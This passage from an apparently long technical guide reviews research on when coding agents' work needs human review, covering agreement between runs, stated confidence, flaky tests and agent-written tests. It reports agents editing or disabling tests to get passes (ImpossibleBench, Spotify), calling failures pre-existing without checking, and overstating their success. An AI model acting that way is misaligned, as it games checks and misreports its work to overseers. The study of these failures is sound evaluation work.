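| Correct programs | 270 | 222 |
| Wrong programs | 32 | 476 |

The automation rate is then 30 percent, and about 11 percent of the accepted programs are wrong.

The gate's acceptances are stronger evidence than its rejections, unlike the tests in the earlier worked example, where a failure was the stronger evidence. The gate accepts 55 percent of correct programs and 6.4 percent of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by almost nine, while rejection only about halves them. A team could therefore use tests to remove bad patches and agreement between attempts to decide which of the remaining ones may skip review. That would work only if wrong patches that pass the tests still tend to differ from one another, which these experiments did not measure.

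### Repeated runs of an agent

A model writes a contest program in a single response, but an agent takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them. Mehta tested agreement between repeated agent runs by having four models answer 200 questions from the HotpotQA dataset ten times each, for 8,000 runs in total. For each question, the agent had to find and combine facts from two of ten paragraphs, using tools to search for titles and retrieve text.

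Mehta compared two ways of using three runs: majority voting, which always submits the most common answer, and filtering, which submits an answer only if all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy when all three agree | Automation rate when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
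| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

For three of the four models, filtering raised accuracy to 87–88 percent at an automation rate of 54–62 percent. It hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro, so it makes sense to measure the effect for each model before building a gate on it. Voting added at most two percentage points, although earlier research had found gains of 5 to 17 points on one-step reasoning problems. Mehta attributes the small gain to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that commit an agent to a wrong path and produce errors too systematic for a vote to correct.

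The gate sends the reviewer many questions whose majority answer was already correct. With GPT-5, it withholds 45 percent of the questions, and the figures in the table imply that the majority answer was correct on about 70 percent of those.

Agreement on the final answer is a better signal than agreement on the first steps, though comparing only the first steps would take less compute than finishing every run. Runs often diverge early, but agreement on the agent's second step predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60.

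Requiring more runs to agree improves accuracy only slightly. Requiring five matching answers raised accuracy to 90.2 percent for GPT-5 and 88.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On some tasks, repeated attempts agree on the same incorrect result, so further attempts will not expose the error.

Mehta classed between 5.5 and 10 percent of tasks as consistently wrong, depending on the model. A task counted as consistently wrong if the majority answer was wrong and the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, even if the wrong answers differed. One annotator judged that about 30 percent of these cases among the hardest questions were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

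Consistently wrong tasks made up 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25 percent of Llama's. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may be ones that agreement between attempts cannot detect, though four models are too few to establish this trend.

### How little three runs can guarantee

Mehta also calculates how far the agreement score from a few runs may be from its true value, which is the share that the most common answer would get over an unlimited number of runs. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials. With at least 95 percent probability, the measured score is within this margin of the true one:

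margin = √(ln 40 / 2k)

The margin is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty, so three matching answers guarantee only that the true share of runs giving that answer is at least 0.22. These margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious, but three matching answers are fairly weak evidence even by direct calculation, because an answer the agent gives half the time will appear in all three runs one time in eight.

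Even a tight margin would apply only to the agent's consistency. An agent that always gives the same wrong answer has a true agreement score of 1. The 87–88 percent accuracy is therefore an average that Mehta measured on these questions, and a team would need to check it on its own tasks. A team also can't read the agreement score as the probability that an answer is correct, because the score's expected calibration error ranged from 9 to 17 percentage points.

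Mehta offers much less evidence on coding. In a smaller check, the same four models each attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. Ranking the models by how much their number of steps varied between runs gave the same order as on HotpotQA. But Mehta had success rates for only ten of the tasks and did not test whether disagreement between attempts predicts a failed patch.

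Disagreement can also be normal when quality is a matter of degree. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) used 584 runs in which agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between repeated runs of the same agent and model than between the averages of different agent-model combinations. A gate that stopped whenever results differed would stop almost every time. Choosing among the attempts worked better. Among three attempts that had followed the rules on using the data, the one selected on a separate evaluation set was reliably better than a single attempt.

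### When attempts share their mistakes

Agreement is strong evidence only if attempts tend to make different mistakes. Suppose an agent is wrong on 20 percent of its attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 20 percent chance of error, three attempts would all be wrong on just 0.8 percent of tasks. But suppose half of the errors come from tasks that the agent always gets wrong in the same way. Those tasks make up 10 percent of the total, and repeated attempts at them will agree on the wrong result whether the agent makes three attempts or thirty.

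Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a voter accepts the output that most versions give. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the versions as individually extremely reliable, but more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

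In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs the agents were asked to write, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million further inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

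One geometric mistake caused many of the joint failures. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but that is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, the circle whose diameter is the longest side is smaller and still contains all three. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages, so three of these programs could agree completely and still be wrong.

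Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. The worst combination of three failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting is a useful safeguard against an unusually bad attempt, but it protects much less against a mistake that most attempts share.

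Ron and colleagues used a single specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 contest problems and found a similar pattern. They compared the reliability gained by voting with the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of that possible gain, but only 27 percent when the same model had written all three. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

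The failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This matters for coding agents because false passes often involve inputs that the existing tests do not cover. For instance, comparing the 25 Django patches that could not handle a numeric password would have revealed nothing if every password tried was ordinary text.

Using different models for the attempts helps, but different models still make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer more often than by chance. This overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

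In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

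Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often wrong attempts at code would agree, because code can be wrong in many more ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends on the range of possible answers and on how attractive the wrong ones are. Different programs can still contain the same error if they are based on the same misreading of the task. In the graph-database upgrade from DepBench, both agents made the same wrong repair, and their agreement would have made it look safer.

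### Asking the agent how sure it is

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of three models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One agent worked on each task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

The estimating agent gave its figure before the work began, after 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps, and once the patch was complete. Before the work, it saw only the task description and the code. During the work, it also saw what the other agent had done so far, and at the end it saw the finished patch. In another version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its figure.

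| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Faulty benchmark tests cannot account for much of the overestimate. If the error rates that Datacurve reported for SWE-Bench Pro's tests applied here, GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate would be about 39 percent, still well below its average estimate of 73 percent.

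The estimates were also poor at ranking patches, and seeing the finished patch did not improve them. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode option to a browser. The agent gave a 45 percent chance of success because it wasn't sure of a setting's exact name. After reading a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better than estimates made afterward, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

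### Doubt during a run and the effect of looking for bugs

For Claude Opus 4.5, falling confidence during a run was a poor reason to call a person. Its average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent three-quarters of the way through. Confidence fell on successful and failed runs alike, and the averages for the two stayed within five percentage points of each other. If anything, the estimates fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded. A gate that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs about as often as failed ones. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since the AUROC of its estimates rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run.

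Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its average estimate by 13 to 15 percentage points and sometimes led it to a real fault. In a task for the book catalogue Open Library, an ordinary review gave 85 percent to a failing one-line patch that added a field to a search. The bug-hunting review traced the code further, saw that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch 25 percent.

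For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell almost equally on correct and incorrect patches, which improved calibration but did not help tell them apart. The bug-hunting prompt reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while a simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced it to 0.01. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell more on incorrect patches, but the difference was not statistically significant. The more thorough review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

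The estimating agents could read files and search the project's history, but Kaddour and colleagues did not let them run code or tests, to keep them from seeing the test results. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent can judge a patch mainly by reading. An agent that can test the patch itself may well give better estimates.

Mehta's experiment compares stated confidence with repeated attempts more directly. On 100 HotpotQA questions with five runs each, agreement between runs predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 across three models. Stated confidence reached only 0.48 to 0.55, and adding it to agreement did not improve the prediction. However, agreement used the results of five runs, so the better prediction required more computation.

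### Stated confidence in newer models

Later work suggests that overconfidence persists but varies a lot between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured how often agents were right on question-answering tasks when they stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 on average and was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was hidden among other material. A confidence threshold that works for one model may therefore fail when a team switches to another.

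*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that three ways of prompting agents for their confidence all produced figures higher than the actual success rate. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen when asked about it. According to the paper, the figures are useful for ranking but need to be recalibrated before they can be used as probabilities.

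A team that keeps records of past tasks can also use them to estimate confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) retrieves earlier experience instead of relying only on the agent's view of its current work. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps and a failed run can show no obvious errors, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72 across four models, while retrieved experience reached 0.86. On SWE-bench Verified, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.775 to 0.846, higher than any Kaddour and colleagues obtained from stated confidence on the harder SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The method does not require several attempts at each new task, but it does need past experience to draw on, and it performed better with more of it.

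Stated confidence also changes with what the agent has just read. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models, including the recent 4.0 Argon. When a user complained without giving a reason, the models lowered their confidence equally on correct and incorrect work. In one set of patch reviews, mistaken criticism led 4.0 Argon to reverse a correct judgment in 8.9 percent of cases. That rate fell to zero when the agent wrote down its main claims, the evidence for them and its confidence before reading the criticism. Writing the same record afterwards had very little of the benefit, so a gate that uses stated confidence should collect it before anyone comments on the work.

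## Tests that give different results on the same code

In the library upgrade from the opening example, two of 200 tests failed. Suppose the harness runs both again on the same patch and they pass. The tests may be flaky because they depend on timing, run order, a network connection or state shared with other tests. The environment may have changed between runs. Or the code may have an intermittent fault such as a race condition, where the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. An intermittent fault is a real bug, and a gate that accepts any passing rerun will let it through.

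### How often tests are flaky, and why

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5 percent of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16 percent of its tests were flaky to some degree. Flaky tests were involved in 84 percent of transitions from passing to failing. *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017) reported that about 63,000 of 4.2 million tests at Google had a flaky run in a single week. That week, 0.5 percent of small tests were flaky, compared with 14 percent of large ones.

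Open-source projects show similar problems. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) ran 876,186 tests up to 400 times and found that 7,571 of them, or 0.9 percent, were flaky. Test order caused 59 percent of these. Typically, one test changes a file or setting that another relies on, or a test needs setup that an earlier one did. Another 28 percent came from the test infrastructure, such as a package that failed to install. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) found that developers in 1,960 Java projects reran 3.2 percent of builds, and that 68 percent of those builds were flaky. At least 2 percent of all builds were therefore flaky, and probably more, since nobody reran the rest.

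Some unstable tests fail because of real faults in the code. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, used language models to sort 559 resolved reports of flakiness in SAP's HANA database from 2023 to 2025 by cause. Concurrency, where operations running at the same time interfere with each other, accounted for 23 percent, time limits for 16 percent, and defects in the database itself for 6 percent. The share caused by database defects may be higher, because a race condition in the database could also count as concurrency.

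On one agent benchmark, changes in the environment altered more results than flaky tests did. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran each of 1,929 archived evaluations of agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified six times, three with normal computing power and three with very little. Results varied across the reruns of only two evaluations, both on the same task. In 23 others, all six reruns agreed but differed from the archived result. Nine of these needed a web page that the isolated sandbox could not reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The remaining seven mismatches had no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. A company's own test suite is likely to be less stable than a benchmark that engineers have screened, and three runs would miss most rare failures.

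### Finding the cause

Reading a test's code is a poor way to find out whether the test is flaky. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, rebuilt two published detectors that judge a test from its code. On projects not used in training, the detectors did no better than giving the same answer every time. The researchers also collected 86 tests of whole web applications that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. The test code and logs together were enough to identify a cause for only 42 percent of them. One test, which waited for live price data, failed 44 times and passed three times on unchanged code, so after a few reruns it would probably have looked like a consistent failure.

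Experiments work better:

1. **Rerun the new code.** Run the failing test many times on the patch, changing nothing, and record how often it fails. Leave out the original failure, since it is the reason for the experiment and would bias the count.

2. **Rerun the old code.** Repeat the baseline run on the unmodified code equally often. This also catches the failures studied in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026), which are repeatable but have nothing to do with the change.

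3. **Use a fresh environment.** Rebuild the sandbox from its recorded image and package versions, then run the new code again. If the failures stop, something in the first sandbox probably caused them. If the old code now always fails a test that it passed last week, check what has changed in the environment since then.

4. **Vary the test order.** Run the test alone, then run the suite repeatedly in its usual order and in shuffled orders. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) describes using ten random orders with ten runs of each. A test that always passes in one order and always fails in another depends on what other tests leave behind.

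5. **Compare the failure rates.** A difference between old and new code needs enough runs behind it. Suppose the test fails four times in 20 runs on the new code and never in 20 on the old. If the patch made no difference, all four failures would still land on the new code one time in 19. With ten failures in 50 runs against none in 50, that would happen only about once in 1,700 times.

| Result | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
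|---|---|---|
| Old and new code fail equally often | Flaky test, or an intermittent fault that was already there | Do not count it against the patch, but report it |
| Old code now always fails a test it used to pass | Changed environment | Repair the environment and test again |
| The result depends on test order | State shared between tests | Isolate the tests, and check whether the patch added the shared state |
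| New code fails clearly more often | The patch introduced an intermittent fault or made the test less stable | Send it to a person |

Comparing results with the old code shows whether the patch made failures more frequent. It cannot distinguish a flaky test from an old race condition, because both would fail about equally often before and after the patch. Ding and colleagues found a similar ambiguity on SWE-Bench Pro, where patches from two agents crashed in some runs but not others. A reference solution crashed the same way in one run, so the agents' patches were not necessarily at fault, but the cause of the crash remained unclear.

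To find the cause of an intermittent failure, someone has to make the failure more likely under controlled conditions. Gültekin and colleagues suggest that an agent could do this by slowing the network, loading the processor, shifting the clock or reordering the tests, and watching which change affects the result. The test needs fixing if a slow processor makes it time out too early, but the product needs fixing if the slowdown makes two requests overwrite each other's data. The suggestion is untested, but it would be a better use of an agent than asking it to guess the cause from the test code.

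### What a rerun policy trades away

Some rerunning is unavoidable in a large suite. Suppose that each of 200 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. The chance that a correct patch shows at least one failure is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A gate that sent every test failure to human review would stop 18 percent of correct patches. Two or more tests would fail by chance in only 1.7 percent of runs, which might suggest that the two failures in the library upgrade are real.

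But flaky tests often fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects and found that 75 percent of the 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs. The average cluster had 13.5 tests, and the main causes were network problems and unstable external services. If the 200 tests formed 20 groups of ten that always failed together, only 2 percent of clean runs would have a failure, but each of those runs would have at least ten. So two simultaneous failures may have one harmless cause. Reruns may not be independent either, since a network outage can last through all of them.

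The usual policy is to accept a test if any rerun passes. Google let engineers mark a test as flaky so that it counted as failed only after three failures in a row. SAP gives a failing test three more tries, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026). The Chromium browser project gives it five more (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, 2023). The table shows how often each policy would block a patch with an intermittent fault, assuming independent runs.

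| How often the fault makes the test fail | Blocked after 3 failures (Google) | Blocked after 4 failures (SAP) | Blocked after 6 failures (Chromium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 41% | 26% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% | 74% |

If a test gets up to three tries and one pass is enough, a fault that appears in 20 percent of runs gets through 99.2 percent of the time. In 80 percent of cases, the first run passes and the fault doesn't appear. In another 19.2 percent, the test detects the fault at least once before passing, but those failures are discarded under the retry policy.

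In return, the three-try policy reduces false alarms on the 200-test suite from 18 percent of runs to about one in five million, which is lower than any team needs. It would be better to rerun a failing test 20 times and escalate if it fails again even once. This would catch the intermittent fault 19.8 percent of the time, almost as often as escalating every first failure, but would stop only about 0.4 percent of correct patches. For a test that already fails often on the old code, the gate would have to compare failure rates instead.

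Rerunning tests uses computing time and delays the result. In Micco's example, a 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to fail three times. Twenty reruns would take five hours, unless the team ran them in parallel. Gültekin and colleagues cite a report from SAP that reruns of failing tests on HANA's main branch use 500 hours of computing a day.

A policy that acts only after a test fails cannot catch a fault that doesn't appear in the first run. If a fault appears in 20 percent of runs, a team would need 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Many flaky tests fail much less often. Gruber and colleagues estimate that it takes 170 reruns on average to be 95 percent confident that a passing test is not flaky. Running every test that often on every patch would be impractical, but a team could do it for the few tests that exercise a changed lock or queue.

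### How flaky tests mislead an agent

An agent that treats a flaky failure as proof of a bug may start changing correct code. If the test fails at random 20 percent of the time, it has an 80 percent chance of passing after an irrelevant edit. The agent can then conclude that it has fixed the bug and leave the needless edit in the patch. Rerunning the test before editing anything would usually prevent this.

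Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in successive stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 367 stages, the agent's last test run ended in failure. The agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of them, but had run the same test on the starting code in only 23. The explanation may often have been right, since 45 percent of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests for the new behavior. But an explanation that agents give for almost every failure doesn't help decide when to stop for human review. The harness should accept "pre-existing" only if the agent attaches a run showing that the same test fails on the old code.

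A third response is to disable the test, as Spotify's agents have sometimes done with flaky tests. This stops the false alarms but also hides any real fault the test might have caught. A harness can make this less likely by running the baseline comparison itself and giving the agent a list of the failures it doesn't need to fix.

Agents may also add to the problem by writing unstable tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that an automated scan flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as people's. Agents used random or otherwise unpredictable functions more often (5.2 against 3.1 percent), as well as files on disk (4.4 against 3.5 percent), while people used slightly more of the waits that often cause timing problems. The flags are only a rough guide, because code-based detectors performed badly in Gültekin and colleagues' work. A safer approach, which a reader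 described in the comments on the Google Testing Blog (2016), is to run every new test in a loop for a week before letting it block anything.

### The case for and against quarantine

Quarantine means taking a flaky test off the list of tests that can block a change. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of research and industry practice, calls it the most common response to flaky tests, but says it is unclear how long tests should stay in quarantine and how they should return. Google had a tool that automatically quarantined tests that became too flaky and filed a bug report. The argument for quarantining flaky tests is that people stop believing alarms that are usually false. Micco writes that Google's developers quite commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests for this reason.

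A test of concurrent code may be unstable because the code has a race condition. Micco acknowledged that quarantining the test could easily hide the race condition, and said in the comments that Google kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests were hiding bugs. Even a test that is flaky for harmless reasons may later catch a different fault.

Haben and colleagues measured how many faulty builds Chromium would miss if it quarantined every test that was ever flaky. They examined 10,000 builds from 2022, of which 2,415 had a test that failed on every try, which the project treats as a sign of a real fault. In 1,766 of those builds (73 percent), every test that exposed the fault had been flaky in other builds, so Chromium would have missed the fault under such a quarantine.

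That is a worst case, because teams normally quarantine only the most unstable tests, and some of the supposed faults may have come from flaky tests that happened to fail six times. Haben and colleagues also cite work at Apple that reduced flakiness by 44 percent while losing less than 1 percent of fault detection. The difference suggests that selective quarantine can sacrifice little fault detection, whereas ignoring every test with a history of flakiness is dangerous.

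A quarantined test should therefore keep running, even though it no longer blocks changes on its own. Another commenter on Micco's post described moving inconsistent tests to a separate suite that runs up to hundreds of times per build. A team can then see whether a test's failure rate has risen, for example from 2 percent to 20 percent. Repairing the test is better when it works, and language models can help. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that fixed 194 flaky tests, taking about 33 minutes each. But a repair that only adds a longer wait or another retry can hide a race condition as effectively as quarantine. The agent whose patch is under review should not be able to edit the quarantine list or the retry settings.

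### When instability should bring in a person

The clearest reason to escalate is a change in a test's stability. If a test passed all 50 runs on the old code but fails 10 of 50 on the new code, a person should look at the patch, even though the test still usually passes. Google has used a similar signal in a tool that detects when a test's flakiness changes and tries to identify the edit that caused it.

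Patches that affect threads, locks, caches or shared data need a stricter rule. A single unexplained crash, hang or corrupted record should be enough for the agent to escalate, because the failure is so likely not to recur in ordinary reruns. New tests also need care because they have no history and often cannot run on the old code. If a new test is unstable, the agent should first try to find out why, and if it can't, it should ask a person to decide.

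Most other instability does not need a reviewer. A test that fails equally often on old and new code belongs in the team's bug tracker, and a broken sandbox should be reported to whoever maintains it. Sending these cases to the patch reviewer would recreate the false alarms that led teams to adopt reruns.

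## Tests the agent writes, changes or is trained to pass

An agent can edit or disable a failing test, and agents often write new tests for their own code. The results used to decide whether a human should review the work may therefore come partly from tests the agent wrote or changed. If the agent misread the task, its tests may contain the same misreading. An agent that read the task correctly may still change a test, or write code that fits only that test, because it was told to get a pass. A model can also favor passing tests over solving the task because its training rewarded passes. Protecting the test files doesn't correct a misreading, so a team needs to know which of these problems it has.

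### A misread rule in both code and test

Suppose a shop asks an agent to add a 7 percent sales tax to its invoices. The code should calculate the tax on the invoice total, then round it to the nearest cent. The agent's code instead rounds the tax on each item and adds the results. For three items at $1.05 each, the tax per item is 7.35 cents, which rounds to 7, so the agent's code charges 21 cents. The correct tax is 7 percent of $3.15, or 22.05 cents, which rounds to 22.

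The agent then writes a test with this invoice, works out the answer the same way, and expects 21 cents. The test passes. If someone later corrects the code, the test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake. Other tests of the same function would behave differently:

| Test | On the agent's code | On correct code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, expects 7 cents | Passes | Passes | Cannot tell the two apart |
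| Three items, expects 21 cents | Passes | Fails | Protects the fault |
| Three items, expects 22 cents | Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault |
| Three items, expects 23 cents | Fails | Fails | Useless |

The useful test, which expects 22 cents, is also the one most likely to be lost, because tools that generate tests usually treat the current code as correct and repair or discard any test that fails on it.

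### How often generated tests protect a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured how often each of these outcomes occurs. They took 145 changes already merged into the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted 60,780 small faults, such as a reversed comparison or an altered constant. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model could write a test that exposed it.

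Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the faulty versions. It saw the code before the change and the faulty code after it, but never the correct code. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
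| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The 8 to 17 percent in the top row applies only to code with a fault that the project's tests have missed, so it is not the share of all AI-written tests that are wrong. But it understates the problem among the tests a team would keep, because teams normally discard tests that fail. Of the tests that passed, 21 percent in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas protected the fault.

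In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error. A person who knew the function would probably have noticed the mistake, but the experiment simulated a developer who accepts generated tests without reading them.

Such tests also stay useful as a project changes. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through as many as 49 later changes to the project. By the end, 83 to 91 percent of the tests still caught their fault, and nearly all the rest dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests eventually caught 36 percent of these faults in SciPy, but only 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas.

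The model had little chance to do better in this experiment because, without a separate specification, it had to infer the intended behavior from the code. A stronger model with a written requirement should write tests that accept fewer faults as correct behavior.

### Tests based on a written specification

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a description of the intended behavior improved the tests that models wrote, but not enough to make them reliable. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. They then ran the suites on faulty versions of each application, with a single requirement broken in each version. Planting small faults to check whether tests detect them is called mutation testing.

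Claude Opus 5 wrote the best tests. The correct application passed 96 percent of them, but they caught only 55.5 percent of the planted faults. GPT-6 Astra's tests caught 50.1 percent, and the other four agents' tests each caught less than 40 percent. In one case, a command had to accept several file paths, and the faulty version ignored the second. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two paths and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one and missed it.

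The same models were much better at building the applications than at testing them. When Claude Opus 5 wrote a program from the specification, the program passed 92 percent of the reference tests. The planted faults were deliberately narrow, and most made only one reference test fail, so the models' test suites would probably catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

Agents' tests can also reject correct programs. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents built checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18 to 35 percent of tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 percent.

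Models write better tests once someone has established what went wrong. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model given the bug report and the fix wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 known bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught five. That information gave the model an advantage, but a team that has just fixed a bug can give an agent the same information. The agent can then write a good regression test, even if its tests are poor evidence about a patch it is still working on.

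### How much the agent's own pass is worth

In *FeatureArc*, Wang and colleagues compared the agents' final test runs with the results of hidden tests. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8 percent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 percent also passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, while the rate for all stages was 50.4 percent. A pass on the agent's own tests therefore multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.1, compared with 4.75 for the tests in the worked example.

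Testing more of the requirements would not have solved this. In 239 stages, the agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion and passed, and no earlier stage had failed, but the hidden tests found a fault. In 54 percent of these stages, the cause was faulty logic or a misread specification. One of the researchers examined 60 conflicts between the agents' tests and the hidden ones. The specifications stated or implied the missed requirement in 46, and the existing code implied it in the other 14, so the agents had the information they needed.

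An agent's tests and code can also end up agreeing with each other when the code is wrong. When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the test or the code is at fault, and it can change either. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), agents wrote tests and then revised their code against them. Most of the failed programs passed the agent's tests but not the project's own.

Writing the tests before the code prevents the agent from copying its answers from the code, but the tests can still be shallow. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten Linux utilities from their manuals. One stage turned the manual into tests, and a later stage wrote the code. For `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed even though eleven command-line options did nothing. Some tests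 checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option had any effect.

The agents' version of `make`, a tool that builds programs from source code, passed all the tests the agents wrote for it, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and fixing them took about another week.

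The agents' utilities did better under fuzzing. On large numbers of generated inputs, they were typically as reliable as the human-written ones and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more hangs. The two sets of results are consistent because this kind of fuzzing looks for crashes and hangs, so it does not detect an option that does nothing.

### Agents that pass tests they should not pass

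In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what agents do when a test plainly contradicts the task. They altered the tests of 103 programming-contest problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected value, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were wrong. No correct solution could pass, so every pass meant that the agent had broken the instructions.

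GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents mainly edited the tests, while others more often wrote code to fit them. The rates also depended heavily on the working conditions:

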